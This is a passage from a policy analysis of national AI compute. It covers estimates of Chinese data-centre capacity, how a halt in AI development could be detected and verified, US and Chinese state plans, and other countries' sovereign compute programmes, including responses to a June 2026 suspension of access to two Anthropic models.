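How much compute a data centre gets from its power depends on its chips. Epoch AI assumes that Horinger uses older Ascends, which implies 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e and 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, or 1.1 kilowatts per H100e. An analyst who assumed that Horinger had OpenAI's mix of chips would have estimated about 150,000 H100e there, nearly twice Epoch AI's figure.

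Documents provide some information that images don't. Epoch AI expected another Horinger building to open around December 2026, based on a local government notice of a "completion acceptance filing". ChinaTalk used tender documents to help estimate rented capacity. Customs records can reveal chips that sellers want to hide. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI calls this gap consistent with smuggling, though careless record-keeping could explain part of it.

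None of this shows whether a site is used for research or for serving users, and the split can change from year to year. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Lin Junyang said that meeting daily demand took up the vast majority of Chinese developers' compute. If he is right, an observer who treated every Chinese data centre as a training site would greatly overestimate the country's effort to develop frontier models.

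Images of one site also do not show training that developers spread over several sites. In April ChinaTalk assumed that slow connections ruled out large-scale training on rented foreign chips, but a reader disputed this. By November ChinaTalk was counting rented clusters as a third of the compute that China could use for frontier training. Plans are even harder to observe. The Federal Reserve left China out of its chart of planned AI clusters because it had too little information, so China's absence from such a chart is not evidence that it has stopped planning them.

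### Three kinds of halt

A rival could stop building data centres, stop large training runs or stop research into better AI. A halt in construction is the easiest to see, because month after month satellite images would show no new foundations or cranes. But it would limit compute slowly. Earlier buildings at Horinger took about two years from the start of the shell to full operation, so a state that started no new buildings could still add capacity for about two years. A state could also give up frontier training but keep building data centres to serve users.

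A halt in large training runs may not be visible in satellite images, since a developer can switch the same chips to serving customers. Outsiders could watch for a gap in new models, but that sign comes late and can have other causes. Lin Feng reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 missed its expected release in November 2026. One source said that new American limits on rented compute could push it into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all overseas compute could stretch the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. Meanwhile, DeepSeek was training its next flagship on Huawei chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. An American official who counted only releases could have mistaken a compute shortage for a deliberate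 halt in training.

Research is the hardest activity to rule out because it can be done with few chips. Two thousand H100s running for 100 days at 40% utilisation perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, 2% of the compute in the worked example, and draw under 3 megawatts. That is enough to test many new training methods. A state that stopped only its large runs could keep improving its algorithms and later resume from a stronger position.

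### Checking a halt by agreement

Several proposals describe how states that had agreed to a halt could check on one another. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty and a system to enforce it, while *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examine methods of inspection and detection.

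At declared sites, inspectors would compare each building with its plans to rule out hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants. Cameras would help show whether anyone had removed chips or tampered with them. To find undeclared sites, investigators would combine satellite and infrared images with the records of companies that sell specialised data-centre equipment, then ask to visit suspect places. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, these methods would be less effective for sites that are underwater or otherwise well hidden, and for training spread over many small clusters. Images of tunnelling may not help much, because a data centre under construction can look like any other underground project.

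Power records could expose smaller projects if they draw electricity from the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, a large load on any grid. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 7,700 H100s and could perform 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The paper cites an estimate that only about 500 data centres worldwide are larger than 10 megawatts, so investigators could plausibly examine them all. But some aircraft carriers have reactors that produce over 100 megawatts, and a state could use similar ones to keep even the 100,000-chip project off the grid. The amount of work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year. After three years at that rate, a project with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would need only about 32 megawatts.

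A chip register would track the hardware instead of the data centres. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, includes a draft rule that would require notification of AI chip movements. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are. An American register would still miss Chinese-made chips and those already smuggled, which together made up nearly half of ChinaTalk's April total. Even a register that covered 98% of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would miss 400,000, enough for four runs like the one in the worked example.

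Knowing where chips are does not reveal how they are being used, so some proposals add workload checks. A large training run keeps thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks, while serving users mostly involves small groups of chips working separately. Firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, might record enough data to tell the two apart. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would use such tracking only as a supplement because the method has limitations. The tracking also works only on chips that inspectors know about, and Beijing would have reason to distrust monitoring software written by an American company.

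The need for secrecy hinders all of these checks, because the same data centres may hold a company's most valuable models and serve the armed forces. The proposed treaty would make checks less intrusive by letting each state's own authorities do much of the work, with international interviews mainly as spot checks. That might satisfy a government worried about spies, but it would do little to catch a government that was running a secret project itself.

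The treaty relies mainly on whistleblowers to address that problem. Even a carefully compartmentalised state project needs researchers, chip suppliers and cooling technicians, any of whom might reveal it. If each person had an independent 0.5% chance of doing so in a year, a project of 500 people would have a 92% chance of exposure that year, and one of 50 people would have a 22% chance. The 0.5% figure is invented, and the real one could be much lower in an authoritarian state, where people may fear punishment. Small projects are therefore likely to evade both power-grid monitoring and exposure by whistleblowers.

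At known sites, the difficulty is inspecting often enough to catch a training run before it finishes. A hundred thousand H100s would need 100 days for the run in the worked example, so monthly inspections would probably catch it. Epoch AI puts Horinger at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100e and could complete the same run in under nine days. By Epoch AI's count, the size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Periodic inspections are already too slow for the biggest sites, which leaves continuous monitoring, and governments have the most reason to refuse that.

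## State plans and compute programmes in China and the United States

A state's published plans are evidence of what it means to buy next, beyond the chips and data centres it has already bought. They are also signals, because officials write them knowing that foreign governments will read them. An official may exaggerate to attract investors, or play down a goal to avoid provoking export controls. A plan is better evidence of intention when the government has already given something up to follow it, for instance by turning away a foreign supplier.

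A rival can learn from a plan what a government's priorities are and roughly how much capacity it expects to have, but not whether it will get that capacity. China has exceeded some of its past plans and fallen short of others. The political scientist Jeremy Wallace writes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments on China's latest five-year plan, that China tends to set low clean energy targets and then exceed them. It added about 950 gigawatts of solar power in the past five years. It has fallen short in semiconductors. Chan (2026) recalls in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to a House committee, that in 2014 Beijing set out to lead the world in all major segments of the industry by 2030. Twelve years later, its chipmakers still had to work without the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits.

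### How a target becomes a data centre

Chinese five-year plans stopped setting quotas for steel and grain in the 1990s. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes the modern plan as a strategic guide that party leaders also use to coordinate the economy. The Communist Party's Central Committee issued its proposal for 2026–2030 in October 2025, and the legislature passed the full outline in March 2026. Ministries and provinces write more detailed plans, and local officials then look for projects that will count towards the targets.

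This system can produce many data centres but little useful computing. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in the DigiChina forum that local governments raced to build data centres to meet digitalisation targets, often without checking whether the grid could supply them or whether anyone wanted to use them. State-owned companies and government agencies also preferred to keep their own small data centres, which competed with the big cloud companies for scarce AI chips. In July 2026 a manager at a computing hub in Zhengzhou said that central scheduling had raised utilisation from below 50% to full load. He had a commercial interest in reporting that improvement, but his starting figure is consistent with Schaefer's account.

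Much of the local money takes the form of discounts. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by as much as half. Data centres that run on Chinese chips often get such help. The finance ministry has also proposed that officials comparing bids for public contracts treat domestic products as if they were priced 20% lower. A Chinese server priced at 120 would then count as 96 and beat a foreign one priced at 100. Charles Sun of Yale, who describes this discount in the DigiChina forum, argues that the state rarely has to order companies to buy Chinese products, because it makes them the cheapest option.

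A rival that adds up provincial targets will miscalculate China's computing capacity. A province may lack the money to build its cluster, two provinces may be trying to attract the same company, or a finished data centre may be half empty. Subsidies are better evidence of what Beijing wants because they require actual spending, but they do not appear as a single item in any budget.

### The 2017 plan and AI Plus

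The State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017, nine months after the Obama administration published its own AI research strategy. The plan called for China to keep pace with the world's leaders by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It noted that the major developed countries had made AI a strategy for competitiveness and national security, which is fairly direct evidence that Chinese officials were watching foreign programmes. This does not show that China would have had no plan without those programmes.

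The 2017 plan also set revenue targets for the core AI industry of more than 400 billion yuan by 2025 and 1 trillion yuan by 2030. China's industry ministry estimated that the industry passed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, which would put it five years ahead of schedule. Yet by Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Industry revenue includes sales by many companies that will never train a frontier model, so China could meet the target without narrowing this gap.

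AI Plus, which the State Council launched in August 2025, is mainly a programme for using AI. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its best-known targets are for adoption of AI devices, agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China could meet these targets even if its factories and hospitals adopted a model six months behind the frontier.

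### AI and computing in the 15th Five-Year Plan

Writing in the DigiChina forum, the economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in China's plan for 2026–2030, up from six in the previous one. The tone has changed too. A researcher quoted in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) recalled that five years earlier, Chinese science policymakers mostly hoped not to fall too far behind the United States.

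The verbs in China's plan are a rough guide to its priorities. China is to "fully implement" AI Plus and "accelerate" work on its national computing hubs and a domestic ecosystem of hardware and software. For chips and other critical technologies, it is to take what Chan translates as "extraordinary measures". The plan proposes only feasibility studies for ultra-large computing clusters, which frontier training would need. Its only reference to general AI is a phrase about "actively exploring pathways" towards it.

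The plan sets targets for nuclear capacity (about 110 gigawatts) and west-to-east power transmission (at least 420 gigawatts), but its chapter on computing power, algorithms and data gives no figure for chips or FLOP. One possible reason is that planners can order reactors but cannot be sure of getting enough chips. Foreign analysts cannot tell from the plan how much compute China expects to have, so they have to look at what officials announced later.

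In April 2026 China's leadership made computing one of six national networks, alongside water, power grids, telecommunications, underground pipes and logistics. The computing network grew out of a 2022 scheme, "East Data, West Computing", which sends work from crowded eastern cities to western regions with cheap wind and solar power. The network links eight national hubs and ten clusters of data centres so that operators can send jobs wherever machines are free. By July a national monitoring platform covered about 70% of the country's AI compute.

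Two investment figures have been reported for the network. The Standard's *China prepares US$295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report from June, describes a draft plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years. State telecom companies would run most of them, and at least 80% of the technology would come from local suppliers. According to The Insider's *Китай потратит $295 млрд на сеть дата-центров, чтобы вытеснить Nvidia*, most of the money would come from government debt, and the sum excludes spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. In July, a spokesperson for the state planning agency said it expected 4 trillion yuan of new investment by 2030, mainly from companies, according to *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) by Xinhua, the state news agency.

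The smaller sum may be the state's share of the larger one, but neither source says so. Neither figure is a budget, because the plan Bloomberg reported was a draft whose details could change, and the July figure was a forecast of what companies would do. The same spokesperson expected about 5 trillion yuan for underground pipes. According to Xinhua, the six networks are meant to expand domestic demand and stabilise growth. An American reader who saw only the computing figure might read it as part of an AI race and not realise that it is partly a construction stimulus.

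Chip supply limits China's plans more than money does. The Standard cites a 2025 Reuters report that new data centres with any state funding must use only Chinese AI chips. Huawei's output depends on scarce memory, so a ministry could have the full 2 trillion yuan and still be unable to buy all the chips it wanted. The preference for Chinese chips is a disadvantage in the short run, which makes it good evidence that Beijing is planning for a long contest.

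### American programmes and who pays for them

The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. The plan lists more than 90 federal actions on innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy, such as cutting regulation and encouraging open-weight models. Its stated goal is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Like a Chinese outline, it does not allocate money, which only Congress can appropriate, but most of its actions need little funding.

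The Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025, is closer to a state AI project. The order directs the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers with decades of federal research data, train scientific models on them, and build AI agents that can plan and run experiments. It compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. In December the department announced about $320 million for the mission, roughly 0.001% of American output, whereas the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of output in its peak year. The mission can also use machines the department already owns or is building with companies, including a planned system of 100,000 Nvidia chips at Argonne National Laboratory. But its aim is to speed up science, and the order does not require the department to build the world's best general-purpose model.

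The US government contributes more by making private building easier. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts and for certain other large projects. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, where companies could build data centres and power plants. It also lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy. A tax law passed in July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. At the 21% corporate tax rate, a profitable company that buys $10 billion of servers can cut that year's tax bill by $2.1 billion. Without the law, the company would have received much of that saving in later years, so the subsidy comes mostly from getting the money sooner.

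Stargate is a data-centre project with no federal funding, though it can easily look like a state programme. Trump announced it at the White House the day after his inauguration in January 2025, with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. They promised to invest $500 billion over four years, including $100 billion immediately, and OpenAI later spoke of 10 gigawatts of capacity. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, said they didn't have the money. By September 2025 the partners had named sites for nearly 7 gigawatts, and the first buildings in Abilene, Texas, were running.

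Companies made the largest investments, outside any named programme. According to Luong's paper, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in 2025, while China's major cloud providers invested less than $40 billion. The Chinese figure is uncertain. Bank of America put China's AI investment at up to $98 billion, and the lower estimate seems to leave out large buyers such as ByteDance.

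### Announced sums and working capacity

The table sets the main announcements beside what had been built or spent. An exaFLOPS is 10^18 FLOP per second.

| Programme | Announced | Who pays | Built or spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's computing networks, 2026–2030 | 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) | Mainly companies | About 600 exaFLOPS added nationwide in the first half of 2026 |
| Draft Chinese data-centre plan, five years | 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) | Mainly government debt | Still a draft in June 2026 |
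| Stargate, four years from 2025 | $500 billion | Private investors | Less than 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, out of 10 planned |
| US CHIPS Act grants, from 2022 | $39 billion | Federal government | Several factories, including TSMC's in Arizona, which is in production |
| Four largest US cloud companies, 2026 | $650 billion | The companies | At least $350 billion the year before |

The Stargate figure of about 1.9 gigawatts is an upper limit, because it is Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's 2025 capacity from all suppliers, and Stargate provided only some of that. Most of a four-year programme should still be under construction after one year, so the shortfall does not mean that the project is failing. But a Chinese planner who listed Stargate as 10 gigawatts of existing American capacity would have overstated its capacity at least fivefold.

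The Chinese figure comes from official totals. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) put "intelligent computing" at 2,185 exaFLOPS in June 2026, up 177% from a year earlier, which implies 789 in June 2025. The government had claimed 1,590 for the end of 2025. Together, these totals imply that additions fell from about 800 exaFLOPS in the second half of 2025 to about 600 in the first half of 2026, despite the high annual growth rate. A chip shortage or a delay in counting new sites could explain the slowdown. As with the earlier figure, officials did not specify the numerical precision of the calculations.

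Announced sums are also hard to compare across countries. Spread evenly, China's 4 trillion yuan comes to about $118 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the four American companies planned for 2026. But the American companies also build abroad and spend on things other than AI, while labour, construction and components cost less in China. Estimates of the American spending also kept changing. Luong's source expected just over $400 billion in 2026 for the same companies that Chan put at $650 billion, and by June The Standard gave more than $700 billion for big American technology companies. A rival who relied on the first estimate would have badly underestimated the buildup, even though no one had tried to deceive them.

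Electricity is the one input for which China has clearly delivered more than the United States. Chan reports that China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about 80% of it wind and solar. If the new plants averaged only a fifth of full output, they would supply an average of 108 gigawatts. Going by the International Energy Agency forecast that Chan cites, American data centres will need an average of about 49 gigawatts in 2030. China's new plants have to serve its whole economy, but they make it unlikely that a lack of power will stop a Chinese data centre from opening.

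### Is China trying to reach general AI first?

Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI but want to use AI to improve many industries and services. He described China as competing to make models efficient, get people to adopt them and put them into machines such as robots and cars. Spending patterns support his account. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Robotics is among the main targets of a new $138 billion Chinese state venture fund.

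Luong argues that this could benefit China through two feedback loops. In the first, companies around the world adopt cheap Chinese open-weight models, and the developers learn from how people use and alter them. In the second, factories and robots that run on these models produce data about physical work, which improves the next models. An American company with a better chatbot can't easily get such data. If she is right, China could gain a lasting advantage in industry without having the best frontier model. So far the second loop is more an argument than a finding, because she does not measure how much factory data improves a model.

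Rendall and colleagues see in China's public behaviour neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from the story. That is a good reason to check American claims about China, but the companies' interest does not make the claims false. The lack of visible secrecy is also weak evidence against such a race, since a well-hidden project would look the same.

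Those who think China wants to build frontier AI can cite the same five-year plan, which includes exploring general AI and studying ultra-large clusters. According to Janes, a defence publisher, the plan also gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare. DeepSeek's founder has said publicly that he wants to build AGI, and Alibaba's leaders talk of it too. Chinese companies might pursue frontier AI whatever officials prefer, just as American companies do.

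The plan's wording cannot settle the matter, because translators use the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* ("general artificial intelligence") both for AGI and for AI that is useful for many tasks. Luong says official documents use it in the second sense. The writer Johanna Costigan notes in the DigiChina forum that the term appears in the five-year plan but not in the government's 2026 work report. She infers that leaders see general AI as a worthwhile long-term goal, not a task for this year. The Party's October 2025 proposal also suggests a focus on applications. It calls for China to "seize the commanding heights of AI industrial applications", as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)*.

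Most of the other evidence fits both views. Suppose an American analyst thinks Beijing is equally likely to be racing to AGI or seeking only economic gains. If a racing government had a 90% chance of funding chips and data centres, and a government seeking only economic gains had an 80% chance, seeing the funding should raise the analyst's estimate of a race only from 50% to 53%. Construction of an ultra-large training cluster would be more informative. If a racing government had a 60% chance of building one and the other kind had a 20% chance, seeing it should raise the estimate from 50% to 75%.

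Luong leaves open whether China's approach is a preference or an adaptation to a shortage of chips. This question is central to the dispute because a preference might outlast the shortage, while an adaptation would not. Beijing's decision to steer its companies away from Nvidia's H200 is some evidence for preference, since a government that expected AGI to decide everything within two years would probably have taken the chips. A government could refuse them and still want to win if it expected the contest to last for decades.

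China could also move to larger training runs faster than its spending suggests. Its largest known training run of 2025, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP by Luong's figures, about a thirty-third of the run for xAI's Grok 4. About 145,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, or 8% of the 1.8 million H100 equivalents that ChinaTalk counted inside China in April 2026, could match the Grok 4 run in 100 days. That would only match an American run from the year before. Bringing enough chips together would also be difficult, because many sit in separate data centres under different owners, and they come from several makers. The national computing network would not solve this by itself, because it is good at sending separate jobs to idle machines, while most large training runs need their chips in one place.

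On balance, the economic reading better describes Chinese state policy up to 2026. It explains the adoption targets, the preference for Chinese chips and the missing compute figure, which would be odd in a sprint. It is much less reliable as a forecast, because the companies with the best models already want to go further and the state is building most of what they would need.

### How each side reads the other

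American and Chinese AI plans look similar from outside. In the DigiChina forum, Chorzempa points out that both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and want to speed it up. He finds military metaphors in the Chinese plan, such as storming heavily fortified positions. Chinese officials used the same language for their campaign against rural poverty, so it is a poor sign of hostile intent. English speakers use "Manhattan Project" in a similar way. Trump's order applies it to a science programme, and Chan applies it to China's drive for self-sufficient chipmaking.

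China's plans more clearly reflect American export controls than American compute programmes. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society notes in the same forum that Beijing wrote the previous five-year plan before the main chip controls, and that the new one puts more emphasis on security and control of critical technologies. Schaefer thinks the controls also prompted the new plan's efforts to get more out of existing data centres. Both infer motives from the plan's text and timing, but the inference is reasonable because the new measures address the shortages that the controls caused.

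There is less direct evidence of how the Chinese government views Stargate or the Genesis Mission. Three days after the White House published the AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang warned in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation. He did not name the United States. In September 2026, as Americans debated slowing AI development, the Communist Party newspaper Global Times quoted several Chinese commentators. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade said that American companies and politicians treated AI as the key to whether US hegemony could continue. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no American company would really slow down.

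Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was milder in the same article, saying that confrontation and vicious competition served no one's interests. State media choose which scholars to quote, so the article is good evidence of the message Beijing wanted to send but not of what its leaders believe. If they do share Ma's view, American promises of restraint would have little influence on them. Speaker Mike Johnson, also quoted there, said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Public statements like these can give the other side a reason to keep building.

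Public plans are least useful for assessing secret work. The AI Action Plan includes high-security data centres for the armed forces and intelligence agencies but doesn't give their size, and China's military plans are no more specific. Sometimes a halt in publication reveals more than a published plan. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Chinese developers still publish their methods and many of their models. If they all stopped at once, American analysts would have reason to worry, though they would first have to rule out commercial motives. Chorzempa notes that nothing in the five-year plan prevents a company such as Alibaba from keeping its models closed, and it might do so to make more money.

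## Compute programmes of other states

The European Union, Britain, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, Japan, South Korea and Canada run compute programmes and buy AI chips, as the United States and China do. An American or Chinese official could see these places as new rivals, as customers, or as somewhere the other side might keep building after promising to stop.

| Programme | Stated aim | Public money | Promised | Running, or next to open | Chips and operator |
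|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI gigafactories | Sovereign compute for researchers, companies and public bodies | Up to €10 billion | About 600,000 chips at seven sites | No gigafactory yet; the largest existing public site has 25,000 chips | AMD, Nvidia or Qualcomm; private consortia |
| UK Compute Roadmap | Public research compute and zones for private data centres | Up to £2 billion by 2030 | 420 exaFLOPS of public AI compute by 2030 | Isambard-AI, 5,448 chips (July 2025) | Nvidia; University of Bristol |
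| Stargate UAE | A regional AI hub | Undisclosed | 1 gigawatt, on a 5-gigawatt campus | First 200 megawatts due in 2026 | Nvidia; OpenAI and Oracle |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Exporting AI services | From the sovereign wealth fund | 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 | First sites, up to 100 megawatts each, due in 2026 | Nvidia and AMD; Humain |
| IndiaAI Mission | Cheap compute and models in Indian languages | About $1.14 billion for the whole mission | 10,000 chips at first | 38,000 chips (late 2025) | Mostly Nvidia; Indian cloud companies |
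| Japan | Domestic AI clouds and models | ¥10 trillion by 2030 for AI and chipmaking together | No single national total | ABCI 3.0, 6,128 chips (January 2025) | Nvidia; a state research institute |
| South Korea | Less reliance on overseas compute | 1.46 trillion won for the first purchase | More than 50,000 state chips | First 13,000, bought in 2025 | Nvidia; Korean cloud companies |
| Canada | Compute for researchers and companies | C$2 billion over five years | A public supercomputer and aid for private sites | University clusters | Mostly Nvidia; universities and private companies |

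The South Korean purchase appears in an OECD policy database. The British, Gulf, Indian, Japanese and Canadian figures come from government and company announcements from 2024 and 2025, so some of these countries probably have more capacity by now.

The EU has published the most detail. In July 2026, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) invited private consortia to build and operate AI gigafactories. The EU and 18 member states would then buy computing time on them. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists minimum sizes of 75,000 chips for each of four medium sites and 100,000 for each of three large ones.

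EU funding for AI gigafactories comes in two phases, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. Medium sites can get €100 million each and then €400 million more, while large ones can get €200 million and then €800 million more. If all seven sites went ahead, the EU would pay €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second, and member states would match both sums. Only the EU's first €1 billion is firm, because the rest depends on its 2028–2034 budget, which politicians have not yet agreed.

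Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said in ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) that the Commission had expected four or five interested groups and heard from 77. Bids were due on 12 November 2026, but in early November EuroHPC JU moved the deadline to 3 December for large sites and 4 February 2027 for medium ones. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* instead reports an extension to 30 December for large sites. Virkkunen attributed the extension to the time that governments and companies needed to arrange money and contracts. A foreign analyst who included the 600,000 chips in a table of European capacity would be counting chips for sites where construction had not begun.

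### Three aims in one budget

These programmes mix three aims with different requirements. The simplest is to give domestic users access to compute, which requires plenty of chips at a low price. India rents them to start-ups and researchers for about 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. Foreign ownership does little harm to this aim. Canada, for example, promised up to C$240 million to Cohere, its best-known AI developer, to buy computing capacity at a new Canadian data centre run by CoreWeave, an American company.

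How well a national compute programme protects a state from being cut off depends on what a foreign government might withhold. Access to a model that runs on its maker's servers can end the day that government orders it. Chips already installed keep working for years after an embargo, although repairs and software updates get harder. A national data centre full of Nvidia chips therefore gives its owner time if the United States stops chip sales, but it can make up for the loss of a model only if the owner has another one to run.

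To develop its own frontier model, a state must give one developer most of its chips for months, which leaves fewer for everyone else. The gigafactory rules work against this concentration. According to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which cites unnamed industry sources, each site must split its compute equally between training models and running them. A 100,000-chip site would then have 50,000 chips for training, or 5,000 per customer if ten shared them equally. The same sources say that few European companies want to rent compute for training, and that demand is closer to 30% for training and 70% for running models.

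South Korea deals more directly with the conflict between building a frontier model and providing broad access with the same chips. In 2025 it chose five teams to build national models with state-funded chips, and planned to eliminate some at each stage so that the remaining teams would get more. Officials who want both eventually have to make such a choice.

### A European programme and one American site

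The earlier estimate for Colossus 2, xAI's site in Tennessee, was about 1.2 million H100 equivalents. An Nvidia B200, one of the leading chips of 2025, counts as about 2.3 H100s. If the Europeans bought B200s, one large gigafactory at full size would have 230,000 H100 equivalents, about a fifth of Colossus 2. All seven together would have 1.38 million, slightly more than Colossus 2.

The sites should open within 18 months of contracts that the Commission hopes to sign in 2027. By then the consortia could buy much more powerful chips, but the world's largest data centre has been doubling in size every seven months. At that rate, it would reach 9.6 million H100 equivalents in 21 months, and each of Europe's 600,000 chips would need to perform as well as 16 H100s for the whole programme to match it. That growth may well slow. Even so, the headline investment of €30 billion, public and private,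 equals about 20 days of the four largest American cloud companies' planned spending for 2026.

### The June 2026 interruption

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government withdrew the order on 30 June. Fable 5 came back after eighteen days, according to aicentral's *Reauthorized*.

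The fear of being cut off proved reasonable, since Washington cut off access within hours and without consulting its allies. But the damage was small because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept working. South Korean organisations had joined the Mythos programme about ten days earlier and had not yet started using the model, according to Herald Corp. An order against all American models and cloud services would do much more damage.

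Foreign governments did not have the weights of either model, so more chips would not have helped them. A government could have relied on a capable open-weight model if it had stored a copy and had enough chips at home to serve the hospitals and ministries that needed it. Sandra Wachter of Oxford argued for something similar in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). She wanted Europe to develop smaller, more efficient models, and doubted that a gap of a few percentage points justified an all-out race. Such a gap can mean months of progress, but a model several months old is still far better than none.

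Politicians reacted quickly. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others could cut it off. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool compute with Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore. In *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, Stan (2026) described Indian proposals for a fund of $5 billion a year. South Korea's science ministry discussed countermeasures through a body led by the National Security Office. On 7 July the European Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. As Sevenard and Cook (2026) point out in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, the Commission concedes in the plan that frontier capabilities mostly come from outside the EU.

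None of these responses is a documented change to a compute programme. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, cited a £1.1 billion investment in AI chips, but he was defending an existing policy. The EU had published its technological sovereignty package on 3 June, nine days before the order. The gigafactory tender opened seven weeks after the order, but the Commission had announced that plan in February 2025. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« On s’est retrouvés sous les projecteurs »*, mentions a French state plan that drew attention to the French developer Mistral within days of the order. This plan is the most likely exception, but officials can rarely draft one so fast, and nothing shows that the order caused it.

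The later delays are better evidence of how European governments responded to the interruption than the speeches are. If the interruption had led them to treat compute as an emergency, they could have found the money ahead of the normal budget cycle. But Virkkunen explained in Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende* that national parliaments still had to decide according to their budget calendars. The order may still affect programmes that governments design in 2027.

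### New rivals at the frontier?

Mistral is the most plausible new competitor outside the United States and China. Observer's *Arthur Mensch’s Mistral Is Europe’s Best Bet for Sovereign A.I* (2026) reports that Mistral borrowed $830 million for a data centre near Paris with more than 13,000 Nvidia chips and plans 200 megawatts of capacity across Europe by the end of 2027. If each chip is equivalent to 2.3 H100s, the Paris site could perform about 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation, a fifth of the compute used in the largest training run of 2025. Going by OpenAI's power use, the full 200 megawatts could power about 180,000 H100 equivalents, enough for a run larger than that one in 2028. American developers will probably be doing much larger runs by then.

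Europeans disagree about whether to build frontier models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, complained in a column for Le Monde that "serious people" wanted Europe to leave spending on frontier models to America and China and build applications instead. ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies* quotes his reply that Europe would get only "second tier export versions". He has a point about dependence, but his company would receive much of the investment. The head of the German translation company DeepL took his side in October (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*).

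So far, these programmes are more likely to produce capable followers than a third leader in AI, though a follower's open-weight models could still help either great power.

### Customers of the great powers

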